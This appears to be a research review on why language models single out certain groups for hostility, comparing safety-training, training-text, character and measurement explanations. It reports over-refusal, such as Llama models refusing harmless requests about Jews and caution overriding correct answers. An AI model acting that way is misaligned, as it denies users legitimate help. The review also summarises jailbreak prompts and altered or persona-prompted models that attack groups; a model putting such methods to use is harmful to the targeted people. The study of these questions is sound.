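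Of the ten religions and 21 nationalities that Khorramrouz and Levy tested, this list names only Jews, Muslims, Chinese people and Mexicans. Three of these groups had high refusal rates in every model, and the fourth in at least one. The list can't have caused the high rates in GPT-4o, which came out a month after the list did. More likely, the people who made the list and the people who made the model had the same groups in mind. Ethiopians and Congolese people are not on the list but had high refusal rates in Llama, perhaps because training about Black people carried over to them.

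Most of the prompts came from an earlier collection written by people trying to provoke a model. Some categories had very few prompts, so Tedeschi and colleagues generated more from templates until each had at least 100. Without a correction like this, safety data covers whichever groups the testers happen to think of.

A written policy can cover a group without naming it. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), from an industry consortium, defines hate by protected characteristics and draws on American discrimination law. Its example of a religious group is Muslims, but the definition clearly covers Taoists too. It might not cover people attacked for being poor, because discrimination law doesn't usually protect them. Even when a definition covers a group, as with Taoists, it helps only if someone turns it into training examples about that group.

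### What happened when researchers removed the group names

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a causal test. It audits Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which developers have used to train more than 200 models. In the helpful part, people asked a model for advice, and in the harmless part they tried to provoke it. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmless part, while "American", "old" and "young" appeared more often in the helpful part.

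The researchers then trained three small models on the full dataset and on a version that left out every prompt containing any of 50 identity terms. They chose older models that had little prior safety training.

| Model | Safe prompts refused: full data | Safe prompts refused: terms removed | Unsafe prompts refused: full data | Unsafe prompts refused: terms removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large (2019) | 34% | 23% | 61% | 49% |
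| OPT 2.7B (2022) | 26% | 21% | 63% | 59% |
| Pythia 2.8B (2023) | 16% | 17% | 44% | 39% |

In a separate test, GPT-2 trained on the full data refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans, but only 20% of those that mentioned older people. It refused fewer safe prompts for almost every group when the identity terms were removed.

This is good evidence that examples about particular groups can teach a model to react to their names. The size of the effect is less certain, because removing the prompts also left the models with less safety training overall, which may be why they refused fewer unsafe prompts too. Removing the same number of random prompts from the harmless part of the data would have separated the two effects.

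The number of examples about a group can also overstate how well safety training covers it. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the preferred answers in the harmless part and judged only 12% of them acceptable. They judged 44% harmful, and annotators had chosen these because the alternative was worse. The rest were mostly failures to understand the request. A group could therefore appear in hundreds of examples, few of which show a proper refusal.

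### Whether refusal carries over to neglected groups

In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) argue that refusal generalises poorly from one target group to another. If they are right, it matters which groups the safety-training examples name. They tested 14 models in English and Portuguese with about 44,000 prompts written to get past refusals, covering 16 groups. Within one model, the share of safe responses varied by up to 42% depending on the target.

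In English, the average share of safe responses was 12 percentage points above the overall mean for Black people and 8 points below it for disabled people. The differences in Portuguese were in the same direction but smaller. Larger models were sometimes more uneven across groups. The overall share rose from 2% in the smallest version of Qwen3 (2025) to 16% in the largest. In the largest version, it was 31% for Black people, but 7% for people with mental disabilities and 8% for people with physical disabilities.

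Brito and colleagues conclude that models memorise protections for particular groups, but their training experiment suggests otherwise. They trained a small Llama model to refuse hateful requests and left out every example about Native Americans. Its share of safe responses to prompts about Native Americans still rose from 32% to 73%.

Refusal can therefore carry over to a group that the examples omit. The test was fairly easy, though, because the training data still included many other ethnic groups. Leaving out disabled people would have made it harder. The test also included no harmless prompts, so the model may have started refusing more of everything.

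*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), another large audit, also reports weak protection for disabled people, but its detailed results give little support for that finding. The audit covers 21 openly available models and suggests that safety data contains too few attacks on disabled people. The gap in protection comes largely from Airavata, a small Indian model from 2024, which gave harmful responses to 9% of hateful prompts about mental disability and to between 2.6% and 5.7% of prompts about other groups. No other model had its highest rate for mental disability alone. In a small DeepSeek-R1 model from 2025, the rate was highest for Jews, at 0.59%, and lowest for people with mental disabilities, at 0.05%.

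An unlisted group probably gets some protection, especially if it resembles a listed one. The amount seems to vary widely between models, and prompts designed to get past refusals expose larger gaps than ordinary requests do.

### When a group's name outweighs the evidence

Training that ties caution to group names also has a drawback for the groups it is meant to protect. *The Wrong Kind of Right* (Deng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of parents who distrust a possible babysitter because this person has been a bad influence on their children. On the same evidence, GPT-5.5 answered that the babysitter was untrustworthy when he was a man, but answered no and warned against generalising about gender identity when she was a transgender woman.

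The researchers built 2,032 pairs of questions like this and tested 25 models. Their main measure is how often a model was wrong about the stereotyped group when it was right about the comparison group. The rates ranged from 4.7% to 18.9%, while human participants made no such errors.

Some of these errors are ordinary mistakes unrelated to caution. The number of reverse errors, where the model is right about the stereotyped group but wrong about the comparison group, gives a rough idea of how many.

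| Model (2026) | Wrong about the stereotyped group | Reverse error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 17.6% | 6.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.5% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 18.9% | 25.0% |

GPT-5.4-nano had the highest rate on the main measure, but it made the reverse error even more often, so excessive caution does not explain its score. The three larger models in the table do show a real imbalance.

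Deng and colleagues also added a sentence to the prompt saying that it is not okay to assume the stereotype. This raised the error rate by 64 percentage points in Llama 3.2 3B (2024), 12 points in GPT-5.5 and 3 points in Claude Opus 4.7. The models clearly respond to such cues, but a person might also read that sentence as a hint to answer no. Comparing tuned models with their base versions gives better evidence that later training causes the error. The tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B made the error more often than the base versions did.

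The researchers also examined the internal processing behind 30 failures in each of three open models. In 87% of the failures in Llama 3.1 8B, an intermediate layer favoured the correct answer before the final layer reversed it. Switching off ten attention heads, which carry information between words, corrected 83% of Llama's failures but only 17% of Gemma's. In Llama, at least, something late in the process seems to override a correct answer computed earlier.

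Disability is hard to place on a list of neglected groups because many older models protected disabled people poorly, while GPT-5.4 seems to treat the topic with great caution. Its error rate on questions about disability was 49%, its highest for any category.

Similar caution can make a model refuse harmless requests. *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024) reports that the Llama 2 chat models, from 2023, refused 17% to 35% of a set of non-toxic prompts, depending on model size, and that refusals varied by demographic group. The earlier Llama 1, which lacked this safety training, answered them all. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama 3.1 8B (2024) refused 16% of harmless prompts about Jews, about twice its average rate. Its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

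### Two versions of the explanation

The safety-training explanation has two versions, which make nearly opposite predictions. In the gap version, the model is most hostile to groups that safety training neglected, because it has learned less about refusing to attack them. In the reversal version, safety training marks certain groups as protected, and when someone pushes the model to do the opposite of what it learned, it attacks those groups first.

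The gap version works through refusals. If *h* is the share of requests about a group that a model would answer with hostility before safety training, and *r* is its refusal rate afterward, then

*named-target rate* = *h* × (1 − *r*),

assuming that the model refuses hostile and harmless answers equally often. Group A in these invented figures has more hostile text written about it and much better protection than group B.

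| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile answers before safety training | 40% | 10% |
| Refusal rate after safety training | 95% | 60% |
| Hostile answers with the training intact | 2% | 4% |
| Hostile answers with all refusals removed | 40% | 10% |
| Hostile answers with the training inverted | 60% | 12% |

With the safety training intact, B gets twice as many hostile answers as A, as the gap version predicts. The gap version also predicts that more training examples about B would reduce hostility toward it, and that a model free to choose its target would tend to pick groups like B.

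An alteration that removed only half of the refusals would raise the rates to 21% for A and 7% for B. A's rate would be higher only because fewer refusals hid the model's earlier hostility, though the model might seem to have become hostile to a group it used to protect. A change in ranking is therefore not enough to support the reversal version, which requires the altered model to be *more* hostile to A than it would have been without safety training, as with the 60% rate in the last row.

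The reversal version assumes that a model must learn to recognise an attack on a group in order to refuse it. If antisemitism is one of the clearest examples of what an assistant should never write, a model trained to behave badly might produce it early. This would fit the character explanation if the hostile character were the assistant's opposite. It would also explain why an altered model might attack Jews when nobody asked about them.

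This argument has not yet been tested directly. GPT-4o had high refusal rates for prompts about Jews, and AE Studio's altered version of it produced the most hostility toward them, but the alteration could have had that effect just by removing their protection. To test the reversal version, researchers could train two copies of a base model, give only one of them many safety examples about a particular group, and then alter both in the same way. The reversal version predicts that the copy with the examples would produce more hostility toward that group. The gap version predicts that it would produce less, or the same amount if the alteration erased the safety training completely.

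### Whether unequal refusal is a reasonable response to risk

It may be sensible for models to refuse more requests about groups that are often attacked. Hateful text about Jews or transgender people can feed harassment that is already happening, whereas few people would use an insulting essay about Canadians that way. Developers have limited time, and every safeguard causes some unnecessary refusals, so they have reason to concentrate on the groups most at risk.

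This is a good reason to test attacks on those groups more thoroughly, but a weaker reason to comply when the same request names another group. One of Khorramrouz and Levy's prompts asked for an essay on why Canadians shouldn't hold significant roles in technology companies. Legitimate users would lose very little if a model refused it. Khorramrouz and Levy recommend that safeguards judge a request by its content and intent instead of the group it names.

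The refusals also match risk only loosely. PaLM 2 often targeted disabled people when it could add groups of its own, yet in tests by Brito and colleagues, models protected disabled people worse than average. If developers were responding to risk, disabled people should have been among the best protected groups.

The Llama models' extra caution is harder to defend because they also refused harmless requests. *Position* (2026), a paper on fairness in generative models, treats uneven refusals as unfair in themselves because they affect who can get information or creative help. Many audits, however, discard refusals and cover only the text a model wrote.

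Keeping the refusals in an audit doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a widely used toxicity classifier flagged none of 154 confirmed refusals. A Llama model used as a judge flagged the refusal itself as a possible harm in only about one case in fifteen. In an audit that relies on tools like these, the group a model refuses most often looks like the one it treats best.

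## The measurement explanation: prompts and judges create part of the skew

Tools that overlook refusals are one way a study can make some groups look more heavily targeted than they are. The choice of groups, prompt wording, allowed answers and judge can do the same. In the extreme case, a model that was equally hostile to everyone could still seem to single out Jews or Muslims.

### The choice of groups

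A ranking can include only the groups a study counts, and the lists of groups differ a good deal between studies. *ModelCitizens* covers eight groups, including Jews and Muslims but not disabled people. *Navigating the digital spectrum* covers ten, including Christians, men and white people. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tests seven, including disabled people and immigrants but not Jews.

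Researchers often choose which groups to include for practical reasons. The *ModelCitizens* team began with 13 groups and kept the eight most likely to face online hate in North America that also had enough members on the website where the team recruited annotators. Language also narrows the choice. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that most datasets for testing fairness are only in English, so they can easily omit a group that people attack mainly in other languages.

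How finely a list divides people also matters, at least for free-choice shares. Suppose 40 of 100 hostile outputs attack LGBTQ+ people and 25 attack Jews. LGBTQ+ people rank first if the researcher counts them as one group, but Jews rank first if the researcher splits those 40 attacks evenly among gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people.

### Prompts that decide the answer

Some prompts give a model little opportunity to treat groups differently. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same six prompts, three negative and three neutral or positive, about each of 34 groups. All the hateful texts came from six models released between 2022 and 2024, such as OPT 6.7B and Mistral 7B, while GPT-5-nano (2025) wrote none. Excluding refusals, the share of texts that were hateful ranged from 38% to 53% across the groups.

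That range is narrow, but a model that did what each prompt asked would score about 50% for every group, so a design like this could hide a real skew.

Other prompts force a model to show a preference by making it choose between two outcomes, such as saving some number of people in one country or in another. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) used such prompts and reported that GPT-4o valued American lives below Chinese lives and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones.

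Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, had GPT-4o compare pairs from the same 11 countries on two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that answer for every pair, so all 11 countries scored the same.

The apparent ranking therefore depends on the format, but the neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o treats nationalities equally. Safety training probably teaches a model to answer that all lives have equal value, but the model could still favour some groups in tasks where the comparison is less obvious. A forced choice may reveal a real, very slight leaning, but it can also make that leaning look strong because the model has to choose one option every time.

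AE Studio's questions allowed the altered GPT-4o to wish every group well, but the rabbit hole instructions told PaLM 2 to make a text more toxic, so it could avoid hostility only by refusing or failing at the task. PaLM 2's choice of targets is therefore weaker evidence about whom it would attack without such instructions.

Small changes to a prompt can also change a model's answers. Khan and colleagues put 180 opinion questions to five models from 2024 and early 2025. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for an option's number instead of its text, often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, telling Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models (2025) to accept a statement's premise raised their agreement with a claim of racial superiority by an average of 1.32 points on a 0-to-3 scale.

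Prompt wording creates a skew only if it suits some stereotypes better than others. A prompt about banking, for example, gives a model more opportunity to repeat stereotypes of Jews than of Muslims. A change that affects every group equally raises or lowers all the hostility rates without changing their order.

### Why a group's name can mislead a judge

A classifier learns to recognise hate from labelled examples. If most of the examples that mention gay people are abusive, it can learn to treat the word "gay" as a sign of abuse. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a well-known cause of false alarms on text that mentions groups often attacked online.

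Researchers tested four toxicity classifiers on 1,954 English and Spanish recordings. One classifier, which saw only transcripts, flagged harmless speech more often when it mentioned women or Muslims than when it mentioned no group. A version that also heard the audio made no such errors for speech that mentioned Muslims. Correcting mistakes in the transcripts hardly helped, so the errors came mainly from the classifiers. But another text classifier made fewer false alarms when a recording mentioned a group.

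Becker and colleagues found an extreme case with Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier. It correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones. Many of the harmless texts that classifiers flagged contained the word "gay", including one whose speaker was glad to be gay. The error did not appear in an earlier study that used different cut-off scores, so the researchers attribute it to their own cut-offs. They had chosen the cut-offs that worked best across all the groups combined, but these worked very badly for texts about gay people.

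Newer language models make subtler errors. Becker and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini (2025) as a judge against human labels on the earlier study's texts. It caught 91.8% of the hateful texts but also flagged 748 (about 18%) of the harmless ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hateful texts caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.96 for Christians but 0.75 for Asian people and 0.76 for Black people.

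An F1 score doesn't show whether the judge missed hateful text or flagged harmless text, and it depends on how much of the text is hateful. Differences in F1 between groups therefore suggest that the judge may treat groups unequally, but they can't show which groups' measured rates of hate are too high.

### Changing only the name of the group

Comparing a judge's errors across groups is difficult because people write different things about different groups. Wang and Song avoided this problem by using 421 sentence templates, 325 hateful and 96 not, from HateCheck, a test suite for hate speech detectors. They inserted each of seven groups (women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants) into every template. Four models labelled the resulting sentences.

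| Model (2026) | Balanced accuracy on HateCheck | Hateful templates where the group's name changed the verdict | Extra misses for women, compared with other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 96.6% | 6.2% | 4.4 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 96.5% | 2.2% | 1.6 points |
| Hy4 Preview | 95.9% | 10.5% | 8.3 points |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 95.3% | 0.9% | No clear difference |

MiniMax was the least accurate of the four judges but the least affected by the group's name. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a judge treats groups equally.

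When Hy4 missed a hateful sentence about women, its explanation often called the sentence personal dislike of an individual, even though it called the same sentence about another group an attack on that group. This contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed hate against women.

Some of these verdicts are defensible, because the same wording can mean different things when the group changes. A threat to kill "that woman" may use "woman" only to identify a person, whereas a threat to kill "that trans person" makes the identity more prominent. But this doesn't justify Hy4's failure to flag a sentence calling women in general sickening.

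Wang and Song next gave the models HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. The gap for women narrowed slightly in Hy4 and DeepSeek, but chance could explain the change. Hy4's extra misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points because the definition doesn't mention immigration status. A definition meant to make a judge more consistent can therefore lower the measured hostility toward any group it omits.

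False alarms followed a different pattern. In the full test suite, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Many of these errors involved slurs that members of a group use among themselves, which the suite includes for only some groups. On the matching templates, the excess for Black people was 3.6 points, so much of the apparent bias came from the choice of test sentences.

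### Detection quality depends on the test

*Navigating the digital spectrum* reports larger differences between groups. Its eight Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models averaged an AUC of 0.69 for LGBTQ+ people, 0.58 for Black people and 0.57 for women. AUC is the probability that a model gives a random hateful text a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Gemma 3 27B flagged 96% of the hateful texts about LGBTQ+ people, 85% of those about Jews and 59% of those about women. Since about half of the test texts were hateful, its precision figures imply that it also flagged roughly 67%, 54% and 46% of the harmless texts about these groups. If 5% of the outputs about each group were hostile, this model would flag about 68% of the outputs about LGBTQ+ people and 47% of those about women.

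*ModelCitizens* gives nearly the opposite result for women. Five of the ten existing detectors it compared were most accurate on posts about women. One of the five, OpenAI's moderation system, was 74% accurate on posts about women and 54% on posts about Black people. The test had only about 84 posts per group, so each figure has a margin of error of around ten points. The posts were also machine-written, and members of the group each post was about decided the correct labels. The groups that judges handle badly probably vary, and a judge's results on one kind of text may not carry over to another.

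The correct label for a post can depend on who rates it. In *ModelCitizens*, three members of the target group and three outsiders rated each post, and the two sides disagreed on 27.5% of posts. For posts about women, LGBTQ+ people, Jews and Black people, outsiders often saw harm where members saw none. For posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that members saw. A judge that agreed perfectly with outsiders would therefore tend to report more hostility toward Jews, and less toward Asian people, than one that agreed with members.

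Members of a group also disagree, so their labels don't settle every case. Context can also change how people label a post. Showing annotators the comments before and after a post reduced disagreement for posts about Asian and Black people and increased it for the other groups. Similarly, a judge given a model's answer without the question may reach a different verdict than one given both.

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used a statistical model that separates how hateful a comment is from how strict its rater is. They compared nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with human raters and found that a comment's target group affected the models' ratings differently from the humans'. Across a larger set of 33 models, more capable ones tended to require stronger content before rating a comment as hateful. A researcher who switches to a newer judge may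 therefore see measured hostility fall even if the texts are the same.

Agreement between models is only weak evidence that their ratings are reliable. In the same study, models agreed fairly well about whether comments called for violence, even though they used the steps of that rating scale in an inconsistent order.

### Correcting an observed rate

The effect of a judge's errors is easiest to see with two groups that have the same true hostile rate. Suppose 5% of the outputs about each group are hostile and the judge catches 90% of them. It wrongly flags 1% of the harmless outputs about group A and 6% of those about group B. The observed rates are

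- group A: 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 5.5%
- group B: 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.06 = 10.2%.

Group B appears to receive almost twice as much hostility, though the model treated both groups the same.

The share of hostile outputs that a judge catches is its *sensitivity*, and the share of harmless outputs that it leaves unflagged is its *specificity*. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes estimating both from a sample that humans and the judge have labelled. Rearranging the calculation above then gives the true rate, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows in deriving a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

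*true rate* = (*observed rate* + *specificity* − 1) ÷ (*sensitivity* + *specificity* − 1).

For group B, this is (0.102 + 0.94 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.94 − 1) = 0.042 ÷ 0.84 = 5%. The same calculation for group A, with a specificity of 0.99, also gives 5%.

The formula is unreliable when the judge is little better than chance, because the denominator is then close to zero, and it is undefined when the denominator is exactly zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a denominator of only 0.09 for one judge marking Gemma 3 12B's answers to biology questions. At that value, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by about 11 points.

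The correction also fails when researchers use one set of error rates for groups whose error rates differ. If they averaged the two false-alarm rates in the example and used 3.5% for both groups, the corrected rates would be 2.3% for A and 7.7% for B. This would widen a false gap from less than twofold to more than threefold. Fiedler studied the same mistake in comparisons between models and found a case in which the corrected result favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

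Very low observed rates are also hard to correct. If the judge flagged 4% of the outputs about group B, the formula would give an impossible true rate of −2.4%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) adds that an observed rate of zero provides almost no information about the true rate when the judge misses most problems. It also warns against mixing levels of measurement, such as applying error rates for whole conversations to a count of single answers.

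### Whether a judge could create a fivefold gap

Defenders of the main findings can reply that these errors are too small to explain them. AE Studio reported a nearly fivefold gap between hostility toward Jews and hostility toward Black people, while the judge in the worked example didn't double the rate.

The reply depends heavily on how common hostility is. In the table below, the judge stays the same and only the true rate of hostility changes, always remaining equal for both groups.

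| True rate for both groups | Observed rate for A | Observed rate for B | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 6.1% | 5.6 times |
| 1% | 1.9% | 6.8% | 3.6 times |
| 5% | 5.5% | 10.2% | 1.9 times |
| 20% | 18.8% | 22.8% | 1.2 times |
| 80% | 72.2% | 73.2% | Almost none |

When hostility is rare, nearly everything the judge flags is a false alarm, so the measured gap approaches the sixfold difference between the two false-alarm rates. When the true rate is below about 0.28%, this judge alone creates a gap of at least fivefold. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the same point about moderation. If 0.1% of posts break the rules and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the posts it flags are harmless.

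AE Studio's altered model was probably well above that range. If its figures came from one measure, the rate for Jews was above 10%. In the lowest case, with observed rates of 10% for Jews and 2% for Black people, and false-alarm rates of 6% and 1%, the formula gives corrected rates of 4.8% and 1.1%, still a fourfold gap. With observed rates of 20% and 4% and the same false-alarm rates, the corrected rate for Jews is 4.9 times the rate for Black people.

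For judging errors to produce the whole gap in the lowest case, a judge that caught 90% of hostile answers would have to flag at least 8% of the harmless answers about Jews and no more than 2% of those about Black people. If the measured hostility rates were 20% for Jews and 4% for Black people, it would have to flag at least 17% of the harmless answers about Jews. GPT-5-mini's overall false-alarm rate of about 18% shows that a judge can be that inaccurate, but the errors would also have to fall mostly on one group. Wang and Song's results on matching templates don't suggest such a large imbalance, though they didn't test sentences about Jews.

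Missed hate is an even less likely cause. To produce a fivefold gap through missed hate alone, a judge would have to catch, for example, 90% of the attacks on one group and only 18% of those on the other. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Qwen3 4B's catch rates ranged from 24% for Muslims to 52% for LGBTQ+ people, just over a twofold gap.

The reply therefore holds reasonably well for the altered GPT-4o, despite the doubts about AE Studio's labels. It is much weaker for a well-defended model that almost never produces hostile output. As safety training improves, judge error could account for a growing share of any skew researchers measure.

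A judge has even less influence over which groups a model brings up unprompted. It can misclassify a mention as an attack, but it can't add a mention of Jews to a text that began with another group. PaLM 2's outputs were also mostly toxic, so there were few harmless mentions to misclassify, as in the last row of the table.

The prompts could still have influenced those choices. All the rabbit hole runs began with a religion, nationality or ethnic group. A model that moves from one such group to a similar one may reach Jews easily because they are both a religious and an ethnic group. That might explain part of their high ranking, but not why PaLM 2 so often added women and disabled people, who fit none of the starting categories.

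## Where the explanations disagree, tested across models, languages and training stages

Judge error alone probably can't produce the largest gaps between groups, so at least one of the other explanations must be partly right. Researchers can find out which by changing one thing at a time, such as the developer or the prompt language, and checking whether the ranking of target groups changes.

The table shows what each explanation predicts. The safety-training explanation has one row for the gap version, in which the groups that training neglected receive the most hostility, and one for the reversal version, in which an altered model becomes hostile toward the groups it was trained to protect.

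| Explanation | Different developer | Different prompt language | Different training stage | Different judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Similar ranking, because developers use much of the same web text | Ranking follows what people write in that language | The base model already has the ranking | Little change |
| Hostile character | Similar ranking if the same character appears | Ranking changes if the language suggests another character | Ranking appears when an alteration or prompt brings out the character | Little change |
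| Safety training (gap) | Ranking follows each developer's safety examples | Closer to the base model's ranking where safety examples are scarce | Neglected groups rise after safety training, and the base ranking returns if someone undoes it | Little change |
| Safety training (reversal) | Ranking follows each developer's safety examples | Weaker reversal where safety examples are scarce | Protected groups rise only after an alteration | Little change |
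| Measurement | Similar ranking with the same prompts and judge | Ranking changes if the prompts or judge work differently in that language | Similar ranking at every stage | Ranking changes |

The same result can fit several explanations. If models from ten developers all treat one group worst, they may have learned from similar text, or one judge may have made the same mistake about all of them. If the ranking of groups differs between developers, the cause may be the pretraining text or the safety examples, because each developer chooses both.

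### Whether models from different developers agree

Recent models agree on some stereotypes. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) collected about 650,000 stories of about 200 words each from 23 models by ten providers, including the 2026 models GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each prompt fixed one fact about the main character, such as religion or income, and left the rest to the model. The prompts combined 79 possible facts with 36 situations in ten languages. Three language models then recorded each character's other traits.

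The researchers looked for traits that turned up unusually often together. Their measure is

*lift* = *p(trait | fixed fact)* ÷ *p(trait)*.

If 6% of all characters worked in finance but 15% of the Jewish characters did, the lift would be 2.5. An association counted if it was statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2. A panel of 247 people in Britain rated how harmful each association was, and about 15% of the associations met the standard for harmful, a median rating of 4 or 5 out of 5.

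A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models. The stereotype about Jews and money is common to many developers' models. When the prompt gave the character a job in business, finance or law, 12 of the 23 models made the character Jewish unusually often. When the prompt made the character Jewish, nine models gave the character a job in one of those fields unusually often. Among the 50 associations that the panel rated most harmful, the two about Muslims, one with poverty and one with low education, each appeared in only one model.

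Le Jeune and colleagues attribute the overlap to shared pretraining data and similar methods of later training. Their data can't separate these causes because all 23 models had been through both stages. The same three models also identified the traits in every story, so they could have made the same errors, although manual checks in English and French found few invented traits. The stereotypes appeared in ordinary stories and are much milder than elicited hostility. They show that material a model could use to attack Jews is widely available, but not that a hostile model would use it.

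Three-quarters of the harmful associations appeared in fewer than half of the models. Part of this disagreement comes from the cut-off, since a lift of 1.9 counts as no association. Developers still seem to make some difference, because the number of harmful associations ranged from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash.

The target groups seem to vary more when the outputs are openly hostile. In their persona experiment with four Chinese models, Liu and colleagues list the groups that drew the most toxic answers when a model had to speak as "a nasty person". The Perspective classifier scored the answers from 0 to 1.

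| Model | Groups with the highest scores |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Younger sisters (0.92), middle school students (0.86) |
| Qwen-Turbo | Rural people (0.72) |
| Hunyuan-Standard | Sons (0.69) |
| Ernie 4.5 Turbo | Male classmates and people from Liaoning, a Chinese province (0.60 each) |

These differences are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers tested 240 groups and kept only the most toxic of three answers for each combination of persona, group and prompt, so a single very toxic answer can put a group at the top. Two models with identical tendencies would often peak on different groups. Even Qwen's peak is uncertain, because the paper also reports that its answers about fat men, younger brothers and people from wealthy families scored between 0.78 and 0.82 with the same persona.

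The choice of victims fits the character explanation quite well. Sisters, classmates and schoolchildren are people a nasty person might insult in daily life, whereas a neo-Nazi would target other groups. The gap version also fits, since all four models rarely refused requests about groups defined by age, such as school students. The training-text explanation fits less well, unless the relevant text is about family quarrels and school bullying.

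In *Toxicity Red-Teaming*, Hu, Hee and colleagues (2025) used a simpler test, built for Singapore, and found disagreement. They removed the group's name from hateful sentences and asked six models from 2024 to fill in the blank. A model could choose one of 14 groups or answer "I am not sure". In a second version, the choices came from a single category, such as race.

When the choices were Chinese people, Indians and Malays, Llama 3.1 8B and SeaLLM often chose Chinese people, while SEA-LION tended to choose Indians. SeaLLM and SEA-LION are both adapted to Southeast Asian languages, yet they tended to choose different targets. Qwen2.5 7B mostly stayed neutral. If all six models had absorbed one ranking from the web, they should have agreed more.

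The order of the options may have affected these choices. In the published example, "Chinese" is option A and "Indians" is option B, so a model that tends to pick the first answer would seem hostile to Chinese people. The full list also starts with the three racial groups, and Mistral 7B chose one of them for 91% to 99% of the sentences in Singlish (Singapore's colloquial English), Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Shuffling the options would show whether this reflects racial hostility or a tendency to choose early letters.

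### When the prompt language changes

Comparing languages within one model is a cleaner test, because the developer stays the same. In the Singapore study, Mistral chose Chinese people in some languages and Indians in others. When the choices were religions, it often chose Muslims in Singlish and Hindus in Chinese. Neither pattern fits a ranking that stays the same across languages.

Language also affected how often a model named any group. GPT-4o mini named one for 3% of the English sentences, 40% of the Chinese ones and 73% of the Tamil ones. Hu and colleagues link such differences to safety training that focuses on English. But the figure for Malay was only 8%, and Malay also has comparatively little training data, so scarce data can't be the whole reason.

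The Tamil answers give some idea of what GPT-4o mini might have chosen where it refused. It chose women, gay people or trans people for 40% of the sentences and people with disabilities or mental illness for 23%, but a racial group for less than 3%. It may have learned this ranking from text, or protection for racial groups may have carried over into Tamil better than protection for the others, which would fit the gap version. Jews were not among the options, so the test can't show whether they would have ranked first.

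StereoTales covers more languages, and about half of the harmful associations a model produced appeared in no more than two of the ten. English prompts led models to describe Latin American immigrants as poorly educated. French, Italian and Dutch prompts produced similar sets of stereotypes, including one about immigration. Dutch is a Germanic language and the other two are Romance, so the overlap probably reflects a shared region rather than a shared grammar.

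Some of this variation may be due to chance. Each combination of model and language had only 36 stories about characters with a given fixed fact. If a trait normally appears in 10% of stories, doubling its frequency means about seven stories instead of four. A real association could easily reach significance in one language and miss it in another, which would make stereotypes look more local than they are.

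Chance is less likely to explain the direction of the changes. Le Jeune and colleagues listed majority and protected groups for each language and compared the harmful associations about them across languages. Prompts in a language generally produced fewer harmful associations about its majority and more about its minorities. One of the two exceptions was Christians, who drew more harmful associations in the seven languages where they are the majority. The researchers suggest that in English the word "Christian" often brings to mind working-class immigrants from Latin America. Spanish prompts also produced fewer harmful associations about Muslims, mainly because the comparison included Portuguese, where such associations were more common.

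This pattern favours the training-text explanation, since people in different countries write hostile things about different minorities. It also fits a version of the character explanation in which the prompt language changes the kind of narrator the model imitates. Missing safety examples explain it less well. Languages with little training text probably have few safety examples too, but the number of harmful associations, which was highest in Italian and Dutch, had no clear relationship with the amount of text.

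The same British panel rated all the associations, so the standard for what counted as harmful was the same in every language. But the panel may have missed local stereotypes, which would make the differences between languages look smaller than they are.

### When the list of groups or the judge changes

If the worst-treated groups differ between countries, that may be because researchers tested different groups in each. *Out of Sight Out of Mind* (Elsafoury and Hartmann, 2025) tested 23 models on 270 marginalised and 60 dominant groups from 25 countries. Its ranking comes from older models such as BERT, which fill in missing words and have no safety training. The researchers gave each model pairs of sentences about a group, one toxic and one not, and counted how often the model gave the toxic one a higher probability.

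| Region | Religious groups with the highest scores | Ethnic groups with the highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Arab world | Quranists, Sunnis, Christians | Arabs, Black people, Armenians |
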